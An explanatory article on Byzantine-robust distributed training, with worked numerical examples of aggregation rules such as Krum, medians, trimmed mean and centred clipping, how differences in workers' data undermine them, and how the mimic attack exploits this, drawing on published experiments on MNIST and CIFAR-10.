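# Why Differences in Workers' Data Limit Byzantine-Robust Training

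## Training with faulty workers, and what it means for their data to differ

Byzantine-robust training is distributed machine learning that aims to produce a good model even when some of the participating machines are faulty or hostile. The machines, called workers, train one model together, and a central server combines the messages they send. Some workers may send wrong messages because of a hardware fault, a software bug or an attacker who controls them. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982 for computers that must agree while some of them send false reports. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) extended the problem to optimisation, and machine-learning researchers began studying it seriously in 2017.

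This problem matters most when the machines belong to different owners. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples the predictive keyboards that Google trains on smartphones and the diagnostic models that several medical institutions train together. The raw data stay on the phone or in the hospital, so the server receives only messages, and the data usually differ from one owner to the next. An honest worker with unusual data sends unusual messages, but an attacker may do so too. If the server cannot distinguish between them, it cannot in general reach the exact solution, however long it trains.

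### The training loop and the honest loss

A model is a list of numbers, its parameters, written here as x. A loss function measures how badly the model fits a set of data, and the gradient of the loss at x is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated steps against the gradient. In the distributed version the server starts each round by sending the current x to all n workers. Worker i computes the gradient of its own loss $L_i$, which depends on its own data, and returns it as $g_i$. The server then applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n vectors into one, and takes a step of size γ:

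$$x \leftarrow x - \gamma\, F(g_1,\dots,g_n).$$

In ordinary training F is the average.

Now suppose that f of the n workers are Byzantine, which means that they may send any vector at all. Nobody can say what the true loss of such a worker is, so the old goal, the lowest average loss over all n workers, no longer makes sense. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use the standard replacement, the honest loss. This is the average over the set H of the n − f honest workers:

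$$L_H(x) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H} L_i(x).$$

Finding the lowest point of such a function is computationally intractable in general for neural networks. Theorems therefore usually guarantee a stationary point, where the gradient of $L_H$ is zero, or a model where the squared length of that gradient is small.

For example, suppose n = 10, f = 2, and the model is a single number x. Honest worker i has the loss $(x-a_i)^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = a_i$, and the eight values of a are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The honest loss is then lowest at their mean, 3. At x = 6, the honest gradients x − a are 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 3, so a step of size 1 moves the model to the minimum at x = 3.

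### The threat model

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the vectors that honest workers send, and that they can collude. The server is reliable but does not know which workers are Byzantine. Rounds are synchronous and the server treats a missing message as a zero vector, so a Byzantine worker gains nothing by staying silent. Later work mostly kept these assumptions and added that the set of Byzantine workers stays the same throughout training. The assumptions are deliberately harsh so that a guarantee against such workers also covers a crashed machine.

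Plain averaging fails against a single Byzantine worker. The attacker chooses the vector U that the server will compute, multiplies it by n, subtracts the sum of all the other messages and sends the result. In the example, suppose one Byzantine worker sends a harmless 3, so that nine messages add up to 27. If the other Byzantine worker sends −57, the average is −3, which is the honest gradient with its sign reversed, and the model moves away from the solution. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack defeats every fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that even a few moderate values, which are hard to detect, can do significant damage.

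No aggregation rule helps once half of the workers are Byzantine. Suppose five of ten workers send gradients of a loss minimized at 0, and the other five send gradients of a loss minimized at 100. The right answer is 0 if the first five are honest and 100 if the other five are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong by at least 50 in one of them. Any number could replace 100 in this example, so the error has no bound. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) states the general result for deterministic algorithms. The literature therefore assumes that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine (f < n/2), which allows at most four among ten.

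### Five aggregation rules

Five replacements for the average are common in this literature. To compare them, suppose both Byzantine workers in the example send 100. The server then receives 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 100 and 100. The average of the honest values is 3, and the plain average of all ten is 22.4.

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate k separately:

$$[\mathrm{CM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)]_k = \mathrm{median}([g_1]_k,\dots,[g_n]_k).$$

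With ten values it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, here 3 and 4, so the output is 3.5.

The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. The server sorts the n values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. With $g_{(j),k}$ for the j-th smallest value in coordinate k,

$$[\mathrm{TM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} g_{(j),k}.$$

In the example, it drops both 100s but also the honest values 1 and 2, and the average of the remaining values, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, is again 3.5.

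The geometric median treats each gradient as a whole and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^n \|v-g_i\|.$$

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so any point between 3 and 4 will do. In two or more dimensions, it can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the vectors (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the coordinate-wise median is (0,0), while the geometric median is about (0.21, 0.21). The geometric median has no closed formula, so *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, an iterative method. The survey by Liu and colleagues explains that both medians resist outliers, whereas the plain average minimises the sum of squared distances, and squaring gives distant vectors disproportionate influence.

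Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one of the received vectors. A naive version would pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all others, but two colluding workers can defeat it. One sends a remote vector that drags the centre of all the vectors away from the honest ones, and the other sends that centre and wins. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. Each vector gets the score

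$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i}\|g_i-g_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the n − f − 2 vectors closest to $g_i$, and the server uses the vector with the lowest score. In the example each value has six neighbours that count. A worker that sent 3 has squared distances 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, a score of 8. The values 2 and 4 score 11, 1 and 5 score 28, and 100 scores over 46,000, so Krum returns 3. The original proof requires 2f + 2 < n, at most three Byzantine workers among ten. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) extended the tolerance to any f < n/2 with a slight change that counts n − f − 1 neighbours.

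Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v, by default the aggregate of the previous round, and limits how far any one vector can pull the result away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (g_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-v\|}\right).$$

With v = 2 and a clipping radius τ = 2, the ten differences after clipping are −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. They add up to 11, so the new v is 2 + 11/10 = 3.1. Each Byzantine worker can shift the result by at most τ/n, which is 0.2 here. The method's weakness is that a good τ depends on how widely the honest vectors scatter, which the server does not know.

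### Two reasons why honest gradients differ

That scatter has two sources. The first is sampling noise. A worker usually computes its gradient on a random batch of its data, so the result differs from its exact gradient by a random error. If the error for a single example has variance σ², the error for a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b. In the running example, if σ² is 16, the variance is 1 for batches of 16 and 0.01 for batches of 1,600.

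Early guarantees depended on this shrinkage. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that Krum works requires the standard deviation of the gradient estimate, multiplied by a factor that grows with n and f, to stay below the length of the true gradient. For n = 10 and f = 2 the factor is 6, so the noise must be less than a sixth of the gradient. Larger batches help to meet this condition, but the gradient shrinks as training approaches a solution, so any fixed batch size eventually becomes too small.

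Worker momentum reduces the noise without larger batches. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i.$$

With β = 0.9 the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Their errors are independent and largely cancel.

The second source is heterogeneity. If workers hold data from different distributions, their *exact* gradients differ, whatever the batch size. In the example, the honest gradients vary around their mean with variance 1.5 before any noise. The total variance is 17.5 with single data points, 2.5 with batches of 16 and 1.51 with batches of 1,600, and it never falls below 1.5. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) note in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that momentum likewise removes the noise within each worker but not the differences between workers. The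 early literature did not always distinguish such differences from faults. Blanchard and colleagues (2017), for example, listed biases in how the samples are distributed over the machines among the possible causes of Byzantine failure.

The usual measure of heterogeneity is G-dissimilarity. It holds if there is a number G such that, at every model x,

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla L_i(x)-\nabla L_H(x)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

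The left side is the variance of the exact honest gradients around their mean. For the losses $(x-a_i)^2/2$, worker i has the gradient $x - a_i$ and the honest loss has the gradient x − 3, so the difference is $3 - a_i$, which doesn't depend on x. G is therefore the standard deviation of the workers' private solutions $a_i$. The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4, so G² = 12/8 = 1.5 at every model. G would be zero if all eight workers had a = 3, and G² would be 1 if half had a = 2 and half had a = 4.

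For other losses, no fixed G² bounds the variance of the honest workers' gradients. Suppose half of the honest workers have the loss x²/2 and half have 3x²/2. Both losses are smallest at x = 0, but their gradients are x and 3x, with variance x², which grows without limit as x does. Researchers later adopted a weaker condition, (G,B)-dissimilarity, partly to cover such cases.

### What identical data allow

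If all honest workers have the same data distribution, G is zero and only sampling noise remains. Without noise the problem would be trivial for f < n/2: the honest vectors would all be equal and in the majority. With noise, the damage that Byzantine workers can do depends on how much data each worker has. Yin and colleagues studied n workers with m examples each and showed that, for strongly convex losses (losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), no algorithm can learn the parameters with an error below the order of

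$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(\frac{f}{n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

Gradient descent with the trimmed mean achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. Giving each worker a hundred times as much data divides the whole expression by ten, including the part caused by the attackers.

Training on random batches posed a further difficulty, because an attacker can hide a small push in the noise of the honest gradients and repeat it in the same direction every round. The push is too small to detect in any one round, but it accumulates. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues studied rules that use only the current round's messages, including both medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. They proved that, once there are enough Byzantine workers relative to the logarithm of the number of rounds, there is a strongly convex problem on which every such method has an error of at least the order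 of (f/n)σ²/μ, where μ is the least curvature of the loss. Centred clipping without momentum also lost much accuracy in tests against this kind of attack.

Momentum turns the repetition against the attacker. Over many rounds the honest errors cancel while a constant push does not, so it stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with worker momentum and a sufficiently accurate aggregation rule, the average squared length of the honest gradient over T rounds is at most of the order of

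$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\frac fn\right)}.$$

This goes to zero as T grows. For n = 10 and f = 2 the bracket is 0.3, compared with 0.1 without attackers, so, ignoring constants, the attack triples the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. The result, presented at a 2021 conference, requires a rule whose squared error is at most a constant times f/n times the spread of the honest messages. For centred clipping, the proof covered Byzantine fractions up to 0.1, or one attacker among ten workers. The experiments used larger fractions. In them, 25 workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with five Byzantine workers in three of the four attacks and eleven in the other. Momentum generally improved every rule tested.

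The theorem also assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout training. If a different group could misbehave in each round, a worker's history would be uninformative, and the lower bound for memoryless rules would apply to every algorithm. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) notes a related drawback, which is that after a worker recovers from a fault, its average still includes its old messages. The paper still describes robust aggregation of worker momentums as the leading approach.

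## 2017 to 2020: defences built for identical data fail when data differ

The first proofs for Krum, the medians and the trimmed mean assume that all honest workers draw their data from one distribution. Honest gradients then gather around a common value, and a gradient far from the rest probably comes from an attacker. Data from different phones or hospitals do not fit this assumption. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018) warned in *RSA* that the rules would become less effective in federated learning, where the data stay with their owners. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, still list differences in data as one of two major challenges, alongside sampling noise. The rules can lose a good deal of accuracy even when no worker is Byzantine.

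### Failure with no attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues give a simple example in the paper that introduced bucketing, a method that averages gradients in random groups and then aggregates the averages. An odd number of workers hold values that alternate between −1 and +1 from one worker to the next. With eleven workers, six hold −1 and five hold +1, so the mean is −1/11, or about −0.09. The median is the sixth value in order, which is −1, and in one dimension the geometric median is the same. Krum, set for zero attackers, scores each worker by the sum of its squared distances to its nine nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score. A worker with −1 has five neighbours at distance 0 and four at squared distance 4, so it scores 16. A worker with +1 scores 20, so Krum also returns −1.

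Adding workers does not help. With 1,001 workers, the mean is about −0.001 and all three rules still return −1. If one worker's value changes from −1 to +1, the mean barely moves, but all three rules return +1.

This kind of error carries over into training. Suppose each worker's loss is $(x-a_i)^2/2$, where $a_i$ is its −1 or +1. Six of the eleven gradients are x + 1, so the median gradient is x + 1 at every x and training stops at x = −1, just as it would without the five workers that hold +1. The honest loss there is 0.91, compared with 0.50 at the true minimum.

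Krum and the medians return a vector typical of the majority, and Karimireddy and colleagues attribute their failure to no single worker being representative of the whole dataset. The coordinate-wise median can fail even when no majority of workers holds similar data. Suppose ten workers each hold images of a different digit, and each worker's gradient is 1 in a coordinate that matters only for its own digit and 0 elsewhere. The mean is 0.1 in all ten coordinates. The median is 0 in all ten, because each coordinate has nine zeros and a one, so the model learns nothing. Krum returns one worker's vector, so the model learns only that worker's digit. The geometric median gives the right answer here because the ten vectors are symmetric, but it would not if most of the workers held the same digit.

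Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with no attackers and no momentum. They made the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest, then sorted the images by digit and dealt them out in equal blocks, so that most workers held only one digit. They report 20 workers in the main text but 24 in the appendix. The table shows the accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, for this split and for workers with identically distributed data.

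| Aggregation rule | Identical distributions | Split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

The most common digit has 500 times as many images as the least common, and each digit has about half as many as the one before. With 24 workers, about twelve would hold only the most common digit, six the second and three the third, and the last three would share the other seven digits. The test set has the same imbalance, so a model that recognises only the three most common digits already scores about 87 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues report that Krum and the medians learned only the top two or three classes. A model can therefore score 80 or 90 per cent while failing completely on most of the digits. Krum's result also varied widely between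 runs, with a spread of 4.75 points.

Centred clipping avoided this failure because it returns the plain average when every gradient lies within the clipping radius of the starting guess. The experiment used a radius of 10. However, a radius large enough to include the gradients of unusual honest workers also gives each attacker more influence.

Larger batches do not help either, because they reduce only the sampling noise. Krum and the medians also do badly on identical data if each worker uses a single example per round, but larger batches fix that. For example, if eleven workers draw at random from a pool that is half −1 and half +1, the median of their single draws is −1 or +1, but the median of their averages over 100 draws is close to zero. If each worker instead holds only −1 or only +1, with −1 in the majority, each worker's average is the same for any batch size, and the median stays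 at −1.

### The first methods for workers with different data

Some early methods avoided the difficulty by having the server hold the entire training set or give the same examples to several workers, so that it could check the workers against one another. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that such methods do not apply to standard federated learning. Three other approaches from these years left the data with the workers.

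Li and colleagues gave every worker its own copy of the model. In their method, RSA (Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation), the workers send models instead of gradients, and a penalty ties each worker's model $x_i$ to the server's model $x_0$. The aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in H}\big(L_i(x_i)+\lambda\|x_i-x_0\|_1\big),$$

where the last term adds up the absolute differences over all coordinates and λ sets its weight. Apart from an optional regularisation term, the server's step is

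$$x_0 \leftarrow x_0-\gamma\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{sign}(x_0-x_i).$$

Only the sign of each difference counts, so an attacker that sends a million has no more influence than one that sends a number slightly above $x_0$.

The error still depends on the number of attackers and on λ. In the running example of ten workers, the eight honest ones have private solutions with mean 3. If λ is 4, two attackers that always send 100 push the server's model upwards with a combined strength of 2λ = 8. The honest gradients at x add up to 8(x − 3), so the two forces balance at x = 4, which is 1 above the right answer. In general the shift is λf/(n − f), as long as λ is large enough to keep all the honest models equal.

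A smaller λ reduces the influence of attackers, but also of honest workers with unusual data. In the example with eleven workers and no attackers, RSA reaches the true mean of −0.09 only if λ is at least 1.09. With λ = 0.5, the server's model settles at −0.58, more than halfway from the true mean to the median of −1.

Li and colleagues proved that RSA converges to a near-optimal solution at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent without attackers, with an error that depends on the number of Byzantine workers. The method does not require identical data or knowledge of f. Its main restriction, as Karimireddy and colleagues note, is that it only works for strongly convex objectives, which excludes neural networks.

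Clustering methods instead assume that the honest workers fall into a few groups, with identically distributed data within each group. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (Ghosh, Hong and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method with three stages. Each worker first finds the best model for its own data and sends it to the server. The server then sorts these models into K clusters with a version of the K-means algorithm that resists outliers. It updates each cluster's centre by computing the geometric median of the members and averaging only the members within a fixed distance of that median. Finally, each cluster trains its own model by gradient descent with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean.

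Suppose group k has $M_k$ honest workers with m examples each, and the model has d parameters. If the groups' best models lie far enough apart and the losses are strongly convex, the error of the group's model is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt m}\left(\alpha_k+\frac{1}{\sqrt{M_k}}\right),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{f}{M_k+f}.$$

Apart from the factor d, this rate has the same form as the one Yin and colleagues proved for identical data, with the group in place of the whole set of workers. The fraction $\alpha_k$ is calculated for the worst case, in which all the attackers join the same group, and it must stay below one half. With eight honest workers in two groups of four, two attackers make up a third of the group they join, compared with a fifth of all the workers. With four groups of two, $\alpha_k$ reaches one half and the guarantee no longer holds.

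Ghosh and colleagues report errors at least 53 per cent lower on synthetic data and 33 per cent lower on real data in typical settings, but they compared their method with algorithms that had no defence against Byzantine workers. Their method also solves a different problem, because it trains a separate model for each group of workers. In the example with −1 and +1, it would return two models. This suits a news app whose readers have distinct interests, but not hospitals that want one diagnostic model trained on all their patients, or workers whose data differ by degrees and form no clear groups.

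Spectral filtering was the only one of the three to aim at one shared model and also cover losses that are not convex. Filters of this kind search for the directions in which the received gradients scatter unusually widely, and then remove or down-weight the gradients responsible. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, applied such a filter to distributed training and proved that it tolerates up to a quarter of the workers being Byzantine. They assumed a bound on the differences between the workers' exact gradients, essentially the G-dissimilarity condition, and a bound σ² on the sampling noise. With batches of size b, their approximation error is of the order of

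$$G^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{bn}\,(1+\epsilon' d),$$

where ε′ is any constant above the Byzantine fraction.

The second term shrinks as the batches grow, but it increases with d, the number of parameters, so a large network needs very large batches. The first term remains even if every worker computes its exact gradient. It also does not depend on the number of attackers, so the bound is no better when one worker in a thousand is an attacker than when a quarter of them are. Karimireddy and colleagues put the method's computing time at d² or more, which makes it infeasible for large models. For a million parameters, that is a trillion operations in every round, compared with about ten million for the coordinate-wise median of ten workers.

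### What unneeded robustness costs

The MNIST test left open whether a better rule could have matched the average when nobody attacked. Two papers from 2025 showed that some loss is inevitable in the worst case for any rule that can withstand attackers. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proved that the more Byzantine workers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) covered the general case, where a rule is set for f′ attackers and the true number is f.

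A rule is set for f′ attackers if, whichever f′ workers are Byzantine, its squared error is at most a fixed multiple of the variance of the other messages. This multiple is called the rule's robustness coefficient. Suppose a rule is set for f′ = 5 and all 20 workers are honest, with 15 sending 0 and five sending 1. The five could all be attackers, in which case the other 15 messages would have zero variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the true mean is 5/20 = 0.25, so the squared error is 0.0625, which is one third of the variance of the 20 messages (0.1875). No rule set for five attackers can have a smaller coefficient in this situation.

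For any f′ of at least f and below n/2, Chen and colleagues proved that the coefficient is at least

$$\frac{f'}{n-f-f'}$$

and that a suitable rule comes within a constant factor of this. The same expression governs training. There are loss functions for which gradient descent with a rule set for f′ attackers either never moves from its starting point or leaves the squared length of the honest gradient, in the long run, at or above this fraction of G². With n = 20, f′ = 5 and no attackers, the fraction is 5/15, or one third. If five attackers really are present it is 5/10, or one half. Two thirds of the worst-case penalty therefore remain when the attackers are absent.

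The penalty depends strongly on f′. With 20 honest workers, its coefficient is 1/19 for f′ = 1 and 9/11 for f′ = 9. When no attackers are present, the trimmed mean meets the bound exactly. The coordinate-wise median has no setting to adjust and always has the coefficient for the largest possible f′, here 9/11. The geometric median has a coefficient of 1.

Setting f′ too low is worse. In the running example, a trimmed mean set for one attacker drops one of the two values of 100 and keeps the other, so it returns 15.4 when the honest mean is 3. The error grows without limit as the attack values grow. Chen and colleagues proved that training can diverge whenever f′ is below f, so when f is unknown, a cautious choice of f′ will tend to be too high.

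They measured both mistakes on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean. The workers took many training steps on their own data between messages, and any attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the settings.

| Rule set for f′ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 |
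| 2 | 53.01 | 79.63 | 9.17 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 |

With f′ = 7, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle two of 16 values, so it is identical to the coordinate-wise median. Without attackers, this lowers accuracy by 22 points when the workers' data differ greatly but by only about two when they are similar, which is consistent with a bound proportional to G². With four attackers, setting f′ below 4 leaves accuracy at about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes.

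The row for f′ = 4 looks odd because the model did better with four attackers than with none. This is probably because the noise vectors were often the most extreme values, so trimming removed them instead of the honest workers' values. Attackers that kept their messages within the honest range would be harder to trim.

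## Attackers that copy an honest worker: the mimic attack since 2020

An attacker that copies an honest worker's message is certain to stay within the honest range. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the mimic attack, in which all f Byzantine workers copy the same honest worker's gradient in every round. Each copy is a correct gradient on real data, but the attack does damage because the server receives that worker's gradient f + 1 times and every other honest gradient once.

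Krum and the medians failed even without an attacker when most workers held similar data. In the mimic attack, the attackers create the same imbalance by copying an honest worker when the workers' data are balanced.

### Two copies among ten workers

Suppose n = 10 and f = 2, and the eight honest workers have the loss $(x-a_i)^2/2$, with $a_i = +1$ for four of them and $a_i = -1$ for the other four. Each gradient is $x-a_i$. If a rule combines the ten values of a into some number, training settles at that number, so we only need to track the a's. The mean of the eight honest values is 0, and so is their median, which lies halfway between −1 and +1.

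Now both attackers copy a worker with +1, and the server holds six values of +1 and four of −1. The average moves to 0.2. The fifth and sixth values in order are both +1, so the median and the geometric median both jump to 1. Krum scores each worker by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours. A worker with +1 has five neighbours at distance 0 and one at squared distance 4, so it scores 4, while a worker with −1 scores 12. Krum therefore also returns 1. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end and averages the remaining two −1s and four +1s, which gives 0.33.

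The honest loss is 0.50 at the true solution and 0.52 at the point where averaging stops. At x = 1, where Krum and the medians stop, it is 1.00. The model then fits half of the honest workers perfectly and ignores the other half.

The shift of the plain average has a simple general form. Write $\bar g$ for the honest mean and $g_*$ for the copied gradient. The server averages n − f honest gradients and f copies:

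$$\frac{(n-f)\,\bar g+f\,g_*}{n}=\bar g+\frac fn\,(g_*-\bar g).$$

The average therefore moves by f/n times the distance from the copied worker to the honest mean, or 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in the example.

G-dissimilarity limits how far the copied worker's gradient can lie from the honest mean. If that distance is D, the other n − f − 1 honest gradients must balance it, and they add least to the variance when they all deviate equally. The squared distances then add up to $D^2(n-f)/(n-f-1)$, which may not exceed $(n-f)G^2$, so D is at most $G\sqrt{n-f-1}$. Mimicry by f attackers shifts the average of all n gradients by fD/n, which is at most 0.53G for n = 10 and f = 2. For n = 100 and f = 20 the limit is 1.78G, although the fraction of attackers is the same, because one worker in a larger group can lie much further from the mean.

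Whether a median does better or worse than the average depends on how the honest values are spread. In the earlier example, the eight private solutions are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, with mean 3. If both attackers copy the worker with 1, the average stops at 2.6, the median and the trimmed mean at 2.5, and Krum at 2. The median does only slightly worse than the average here because the honest values are not split into two widely separated groups.

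Averaging can also do worse than the median. Suppose 100 workers include 79 honest ones with a = 0, one honest worker with a = 1 and 20 attackers that copy it. The honest mean is 0.0125, while the average of all messages is 0.21 and their median is 0. The attackers raise the copied worker's share of the average from 1/80 to 21/100, but 21 of 100 messages are too few to move the median.

### Why filters let the copies through

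A filter rejects messages that look abnormal, such as those with an unusual length or a large distance from the others. A copy of an honest worker's message has the same length and the same distances as the original, so any such test that rejects the copies also rejects the honest worker. The server then loses that worker's data, which is probably unusual.

In the example with ten workers, the server receives six values of +1 and four of −1. The honest mean is 0 if two of the +1s are false and 0.5 if two of the −1s are false, and both explanations fit the messages equally well.

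Past messages do not help identify the attacker either. An attacker that copies the same worker in every round has the same history as that worker, including the same momentum. Worker momentum can expose a constant bias hidden in sampling noise, but the copied worker's deviation comes from real differences in data, which momentum preserves.

Honest workers that draw their own random batches almost never send identical vectors, so a server could look for exact duplicates and count each set of duplicates once. Attackers can avoid this check by adding a little noise to each copy. They can also compute fresh gradients if they hold data like the target's, and in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments the Byzantine workers had access to the entire training set. If the server also merged near-duplicates, it would count two honest hospitals with similar patients as one.

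### How the attackers choose whom to copy

The attackers can copy any fixed honest worker, but the shift grows with that worker's distance from the honest mean, so a worker with unusual data is a better target. Karimireddy and colleagues gave a procedure for finding one, which requires the attackers to know the honest messages.

The attackers first watch for about one epoch, the time it takes to go through the training data once. Over these rounds $t$ they look for the direction in which the honest messages vary most. This is the vector z of length 1 that maximises

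$$\sum_t\sum_{i\in H}\big(z^\top(g_i^t-\mu)\big)^2,$$

where $g_i^t$ is the message of worker i in round t, μ is the average of all honest messages in the warm-up, and $z^\top v$ is the extent of a vector v along z. If workers differ mainly because some hold images of sevens and others do not, z will point roughly from one group's gradients to the other's.

The attackers then add up each worker's messages over the warm-up and choose the one that reaches furthest along z in either direction:

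$$i_*=\arg\max_{i\in H}\Big|\sum_t z^\top g_i^t\Big|.$$

Summing over many rounds largely cancels sampling noise, so the attackers won't choose to copy a worker because of one unusual batch, but they may choose one whose data consistently pull in its own direction.

Computing z directly would require the covariance matrix of the messages, which has d² entries for a model with d parameters, far too many for a large network. The attackers avoid this with Oja's method, a procedure from 1982 that improves an estimate of z with each round's messages and then discards them:

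$$z\leftarrow \frac{t}{t+1}\,z+\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i\in H}(g_i-\mu)\,\big[(g_i-\mu)^\top z\big].$$

The term in square brackets is a single number, so the attackers need only store and add vectors of length d. They also update μ as a running average. Workers that lie far out along the current z contribute most to the sum and pull the estimate further towards the line they lie on.

After the warm-up, the attackers start copying. In the online version of the procedure, they copy the worker whose current message has the largest projection onto z in each round. The target may change from round to round, but the attackers keep pushing in the same direction.

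The attack depends on this consistency. If the attackers in the example with ten workers copied a +1 in one round and a −1 in the next, the median would swing between +1 and −1, and with small steps the errors would cancel. The attack also does little when all workers have the same data distribution, because the copied gradient then differs from the mean only by sampling noise, which changes in every round. If two of ten workers copy an honest one, the variance of the average rises from 0.125σ² to 0.16σ², where σ² is the noise variance of one message, but the copying adds no lasting bias.

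### The test on handwritten digits

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. This time all ten digits were about equally common. In the heterogeneous case they again split the images by digit among the 20 honest workers, so roughly two workers held each digit. Training ran for 600 rounds without momentum. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

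| Aggregation rule | Identical distributions | Split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |

When workers' data are identically distributed, every rule stays within three points of averaging. When the data are split by digit, Krum loses more than 50 points, while averaging loses half a point. The geometric median's result varies most between runs, with a spread of 9.27 points.

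The earlier example, in which each gradient is 1 in the coordinate of the worker's own digit and 0 elsewhere, helps to explain the order. With two honest workers per digit, the honest mean is 0.1 in every coordinate. If five attackers copy a worker that holds sevens, seven of the 25 messages are gradients for sevens. The average of all 25 is 0.28 in the sevens coordinate and 0.08 in every other, so the model still learns all ten digits, but at unequal speeds. The geometric median is more unbalanced, at about 0.38 for sevens and 0.07 for each other digit.

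Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours, and gradients for different digits are at squared distance 2. A worker that sends the gradient for sevens has six identical neighbours and scores 24, while any other worker has only one and scores 34. Krum selects the lowest score, so it picks the gradient for sevens in every round. Real gradients overlap more, and the most distant worker can change between rounds, which may be why Krum reached 37 per cent and not 10.

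The coordinate-wise median is 0 in all ten coordinates with or without the attack. This suggests that the split by digit caused part of the median's loss in the experiment, and the copies caused only the rest. The published runs don't show how much each contributed, because the test without attackers used unbalanced digits and 4,500 rounds. A run on the balanced split with 20 honest workers and no attackers would have separated the two effects.

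Centred clipping again came close to averaging, but a small radius would lose this advantage. In the example with six values of +1 and four of −1, suppose the rule starts from 0 with a radius of 0.5 and uses each result as the next starting guess. The first result is 0.1, and repeated rounds move it towards 0.67. There, the six differences of 0.33 from the +1 values are too small to be clipped, and they balance the four differences from the −1 values, which are clipped to 0.5. With a radius of 2, the result stays at 0.2, which is the average.

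Karimireddy and colleagues also measured the attack's effect on random vectors, without training a model. Every coordinate of every honest vector was +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the attackers copied one fixed worker. The geometric median had a slightly smaller error than Krum and the coordinate-wise median, but all three had larger errors than plain averaging at every setting tried.

The attackers do not need a majority to sway the median when the other votes are divided. With ten workers again, two attackers copy one honest worker, so these three cast the same vote in each coordinate, while the other seven honest workers vote at random. The median agrees with the copied worker in 77 per cent of coordinates, opposes it in 6 per cent and is 0 in the rest.

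Bucketing recovered about 15 points for Krum and the coordinate-wise median on the split digits, though Krum still reached only 53 per cent.

### Stronger attacks and larger models, 2025 and 2026

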